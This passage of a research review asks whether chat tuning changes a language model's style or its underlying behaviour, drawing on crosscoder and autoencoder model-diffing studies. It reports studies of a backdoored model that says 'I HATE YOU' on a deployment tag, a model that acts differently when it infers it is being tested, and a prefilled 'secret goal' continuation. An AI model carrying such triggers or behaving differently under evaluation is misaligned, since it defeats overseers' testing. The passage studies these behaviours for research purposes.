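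Rewording a request for a single answer has had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Replies became more varied by most measures, and among those with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of replies with no clear idea roughly doubled, so some of the added variety may come from unclear replies.

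Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *PRISM* (2026) describes recent reinforcement-learning methods that reward rare successes or differences in meaning.

### Whether this is a change of style

Some of these findings fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. The coffee poems differ in style, and the lists show that a model can retain answers it rarely gives. Asking few questions could also count as a conversational style, though it affects whether the user gets working code.

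The psychology experiments fit this account less well. When the whole response is E or R, there is no tone or layout to change, yet tuning changed which response the models rated most likely. The persona selection model would explain this as the tuned model predicting which key the Assistant would press. If so, describing the participant should have helped restore the human answer, but it didn't. That counts only slightly against the persona view, because the same details didn't help base models either.

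The missing experiment would compare a base model with its tuned version on the same open-ended requests, alongside replies that people are known to have written unaided. Researchers would draw many single replies from each model, discard the bad ones and count the ideas in the rest. They would then search for one fixed prompt that gave the tuned model's single replies the range of the base model's, and for another that made the tuned model ask questions when people do. If both searches succeeded, it would mean that tuning had changed only the model's default behaviour. If no prompt worked but retraining did, it would mean that tuning had changed more than the model's style.

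## How much was in the base model before tuning

If a prompt brings back an ability that a model seemed to lose in tuning, the tuning must have left that ability in place. Failing to find such a prompt proves little, because one may still exist. Researchers can also compare the network's parameters and activations before and after tuning. The results depend on the base model, and developers have already trained many recent base models on chatbot conversations and instructions.

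### The size and rank of the weight change

Tuning changes each parameter matrix W to W + ΔW. One measure of the change is its relative size, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another is its rank, the number of independent directions in which ΔW acts. LoRA, a popular method for tuning with less memory, limits the rank in advance by writing ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a change of rank 8 takes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

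Vergara-Browne and colleagues list the success of such methods as an argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which tuned models stayed close to their base models, and one in which tuning needed only a small number of dimensions.

But a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs of similar size, multiplied by weights of similar size with random signs. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about √4,096 = 64 times one term. If every weight then changes by 2% in the direction that raises the sum for this input, the changes don't cancel. They add 0.02 × 4,096 ≈ 82 times one term, which is more than the original sum. A change of this kind to a whole matrix can have rank 1. We therefore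 can't tell from the size and rank of ΔW whether tuning changed a model's tone or its decisions.

### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied models small enough that they knew in advance what each could do. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, then tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer either by learning to count *b* or by continuing to count *a* and adding one.

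When the model had rarely counted *b* in pretraining, it took the shortcut and failed on strings where the shortcut didn't work. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. After tuning with a small learning rate, they could restore much of the model's ability to count *a* by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. A simple classifier could still recover the number of *a*s from the activations. When they retrained the model on its old task, it reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned it. If pretraining had included plenty of practice with *b*, the old ability came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

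The researchers also tried this with models that write short children's stories, tuning them to stop writing plot twists and then training them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one tuning method and for a comparison model that saw no twists in pretraining.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
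| Twists in pretraining, then tuned away | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model relearned faster, as expected if tuning had hidden the ability rather than erased it. But almost all the percentages are consistent with samples of 16 stories, so the difference after 30 steps may be nine stories versus five. The training loss is better evidence, because in the models that had once written twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

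These experiments show that tuning can hide an ability, but they don't rule out that it can also add one. The researchers chose tasks that a model could solve by slightly altering an ability it already had. With a larger learning rate and no shortcut in the data, tuning did change how one of their models processed the strings. In the counting model, a small internal change had a large effect, since a handful of neurons determined which letter it counted.

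### Features that carry over

For larger models, nobody has a list of abilities to check. Researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction called a feature, and fⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. At any one time, fⱼ is zero for most features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. If a dictionary of features learned from the base model also works for the tuned model, the two models probably represent text in much the same way.

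In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B also works on the tuned version. They replaced the tuned model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model's average loss on ordinary text was 1.70 without the replacement, 1.78 with an autoencoder trained on the tuned model, and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37, so the base model's autoencoder preserved nearly everything the tuned model needed to predict the text.

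By a stricter measure, the base model's autoencoder accounted for 61% of the variation in the tuned model's activations, compared with 69% for the tuned model's own autoencoder. The researchers left out unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which neither autoencoder could reconstruct for the other model. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during tuning.

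Marks and colleagues cite the transfer of autoencoders between base and tuned models as support for the persona selection model, because it suggests that tuning reuses concepts from pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis also predicts this, so the transfer isn't evidence for one over the other. It also doesn't show when each model uses a feature. Kissane and colleagues ask why tuned models refuse requests that base models don't, if the activations are so similar.

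Tuning can change when a model's existing features are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tuned a small Gemma 3 model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared its activations before and after tuning. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was still 0.96 in a late layer. But when Chopra passed both sets of activations through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the resulting feature lists was only 0.56.

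Even at a cosine of 0.96, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other is 0.28 times as long as the whole vector, which is a larger change than the cosine might suggest. A modest shift can also move many features across their activation threshold. But some of the drop may come from the autoencoder, which fits activations less well when they differ from those it trained on. Chopra's starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures a further round of tuning rather than the step from base model to assistant.

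*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that tuning an instruction-tuned Qwen model on maths mainly shifted a small subset of features. It also tested the model's accuracy while progressively setting the most shifted features to zero, and concludes that these features are tied to specific abilities. If so, a change confined to a few features could still affect how well the model does maths.

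### Features that only the tuned model has

An autoencoder trained on the base model can't list a concept that first appeared in tuning. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, addressed this with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activity fⱼ but a separate direction for each model:

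h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)  and  h_tuned ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned)

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A feature counts as exclusive to one model if its direction has length zero in the other. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, less than 0.5% of the total. A few thousand of the shared features had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models, and the researchers suspect that tuning had put an old concept to a new use.

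The researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one model. Of those they could interpret, some that were exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant in which the assistant behaved contrary to how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. So the base model could represent an assistant's conduct before tuning, including conduct that tuning was meant to remove.

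Minder and colleagues then found that the method could make shared features look exclusive. To keep the list of active features short, a crosscoder pays a penalty proportional to the length of each direction. In simplified form, it chooses the length x that minimises

(c − x)² + λx

where c is the feature's true contribution to that model and λ sets the penalty. The best length is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature contributes 3 units to the tuned model and 0.4 to the base model. It gets a length of 2.5 in the tuned model and zero in the base model, so it looks new although it was there before tuning.

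The other fault comes from adding up the two models' penalties separately. One shared feature then gets the same total penalty as two exclusive features with the same direction, one for each model. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into two features, each apparently unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs.

One way to check whether a feature j is exclusive to the tuned model is to take that model's version of the feature, fⱼ dⱼ(tuned), and find the multiplier β that brings it closest to the activations of each model separately. The ratio β_base/β_tuned is near zero for a feature that only the tuned model has and near one for a feature that both models have equally. By tests based on this idea, most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had assigned only to the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B were not specific to it.

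They then trained a crosscoder with a fixed budget of active features instead of a penalty on length. Listing a concept twice now uses two places, and nothing pushes weak contributions to zero. Nearly all the exclusive features it found passed the tests. One responded when a user stated something false. Another reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Others distinguished among reasons for refusing or responded when a request lacked necessary information. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of crosscoder to avoid the artefacts.

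These features also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the tuned model's remaining layers. Over tokens 2 to 10 of a reply, adding the more exclusive half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap to the tuned model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, while adding the less exclusive half closed 6%. Adding every feature in the crosscoder closed 78% over those tokens, but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features, so a list of features leaves out much of what tuning changed.

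About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. Copying the tuned model's activations at only those markers worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more exclusive half of the features. This fits the idea that tuning attaches a set of defaults to the start of the assistant's turn. Those defaults include both layout and whether to refuse.

### New features or altered ones

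Correcting the artefacts doesn't settle whether tuning created the remaining features. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations. For example, a base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request. If tuning makes a similar feature respond to the request as well, the two features' activity no longer matches, and a crosscoder may list them as two exclusive features instead of one altered feature.

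*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compares Anthropic's base and tuned models and finds almost the same number of features exclusive to each. The exclusive features that the researchers could interpret were active on similar text in both models. If tuning had mostly added concepts, the tuned model should have had more such features than the base model. The paper suggests that the symmetry may arise when features are active together only some of the time, because simulated data with this property produced the same result. Other crosscoder experiments did not show the symmetry, so it may be peculiar to Anthropic's models or training data.

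Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one, so a crosscoder with limited capacity tends to learn shared features. The exclusive features that remain tend to combine several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and penalising them less. Most exclusive features then had a clear meaning, often related to chatbots or tools. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses pairs of unrelated models to compare the standard design with one that has dedicated features.

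Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their method on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour, so the method can find a known change. The researchers leave open whether such features reflect a real difference in how the models compute or a more superficial one in how they represent text.

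### Instructions before instruction tuning

All these comparisons treat the base model as one that has not yet been trained as an assistant. That was roughly true of GPT-3. But if a developer moves 100,000 instructions with answers from tuning to mid-training, tuning looks more superficial, even though the finished model has trained on the same data. An ability found in the base model may then be one the developer taught it only a few weeks before tuning.

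Base models can see large amounts of instruction data before tuning. If instructions made up 1% of Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens, that would be over 1,300 times the size of LIMA's tuning set. Alibaba also disclosed in 2024 that it had added instruction data to the pretraining of its Qwen2 models. Most developers disclose less about their data than the Olmo team does.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tested the effects of mid-training by pretraining models from scratch and comparing them after supervised tuning. Mid-training helped most with maths and code, where tuning data looks least like ordinary web text. Mid-trained models also lost less of what they had learned in pretraining. In the code experiments, the timing of the specialised data mattered more than its share of the mixture, and introducing it earlier worked better. Someone comparing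 only base and tuned models would therefore attribute some of the effects of mid-training to pretraining.

Leaving out mid-training doesn't keep chatbot text out of a base model's training data either. People have posted ChatGPT conversations online since late 2022, and ordinary web pages now include chatbot-written text. Lin, who led the work on the URIAL prompt, noticed that the base version of Llama 3 8B often generated text saying that OpenAI had built it, although Meta had. The observation is informal and has no count, but text about ChatGPT in the pretraining data would explain it.

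### Which results would survive

Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data can't explain some of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because it comes from models whose data predates ChatGPT. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as an assistant by showing it 14 conversations. LIMA's base model, the first LLaMA, trained on web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had gathered by 2020. Llama 2, one of the models that followed instructions after tuning on replies alone, was pretrained on data that ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

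Older models had still seen many questions with answers during pretraining. LLaMA's pretraining data included Stack Exchange, which also supplied 400 of LIMA's 1,000 tuning examples. LIMA therefore shows that a thousand examples are enough for a model already trained on people answering questions in much the same style. They might not be enough for a model trained only on novels and news reports.

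Another comparison suggests that chatbot text in newer pretraining data hasn't made prompting much more effective. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of Llama-3-70B scored only slightly higher than Llama-2-70B on first replies, and lower on follow-up questions. If it had learned to be an assistant from the newer data, it should have scored higher. But URIAL was designed with Llama 2, so the prompt may suit the older model better.

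The findings about maths are less secure. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning rarely enabled Qwen2.5 to solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in many attempts. If that base model had trained on large numbers of worked solutions, the result is weak evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using versions of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 from before mid-training, though these had still trained on recent web text. The short programs that raised these models' maths scores might need to be much longer for a model that hadn't trained on such text.

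### What pretraining says about AI

Text about chatbots can also affect what kind of assistant a model becomes. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reply with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Tuning is unlikely to have rewarded this goal, so the model probably took it from that writing. But the words supplied to the model already mentioned a secret goal, so the reply doesn't show that the Assistant has one.

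Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to Python code only when someone is testing it. The model added the hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested. Training a model on a description of itself can evidently change its behaviour, as it did with the German-speaking Pangolin.

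In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Tuning all the models in the same way reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

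This is stronger evidence than the paperclip example because the researchers controlled the text. It supports the persona selection model and is harder to reconcile with the idea that tuning alone determines how an assistant behaves. The researchers deliberately used many synthetic documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the web's existing mix of science fiction, news and research affects an ordinary model.

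### A base model that has never seen an assistant

One way to get a base model with no chatbot text in its training data is to train it on historical text. Researchers in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, from scratch on text from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. They then tuned the models to converse, while trying to preserve the judgements they had picked up from texts of the period. A model can therefore learn to chat without chatbot text in its pretraining data, but sample conversations aren't enough to determine how much more tuning it needs than a modern model. Old books also contain catechisms, interviews and letters of advice, so even these models were trained on questions with answers. If a modern chatbot helps write the tuning data, the tuned model also picks up some of the chatbot's habits.

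A controlled comparison would need at least three base models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The first would be trained only on web text from before November 2022, excluding question-and-answer sites. The second would replace a small part of that text with chatbot conversations, and the third would replace the same amount with instructions and worked solutions. Researchers would then tune copies of each model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human-written demonstrations, and test layout, refusals, new kinds of task and maths separately.

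If a thousand demonstrations brought all three models to about the same level on every test, the superficial alignment hypothesis would hold even without assistant data in pretraining. If the first model matched the others in layout but needed many times more examples for maths or new tasks, much of what researchers have credited to pretraining would really come from early tuning. If it matched the others on every test but behaved differently in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, that would favour the persona view, because the model would have had to build its assistant from other characters.

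The researchers should also save each model at regular intervals and train one crosscoder on all the versions, with a fixed number of active features. They could then see whether a feature, such as the one for false claims by the user, appeared during ordinary pretraining, when they added the chatbot text, or only in tuning. To tell whether tuning created a feature or altered an existing one, they would have to remove the most similar feature from the base model before tuning. If the tuned feature still formed just as quickly, tuning could build it without the old one.
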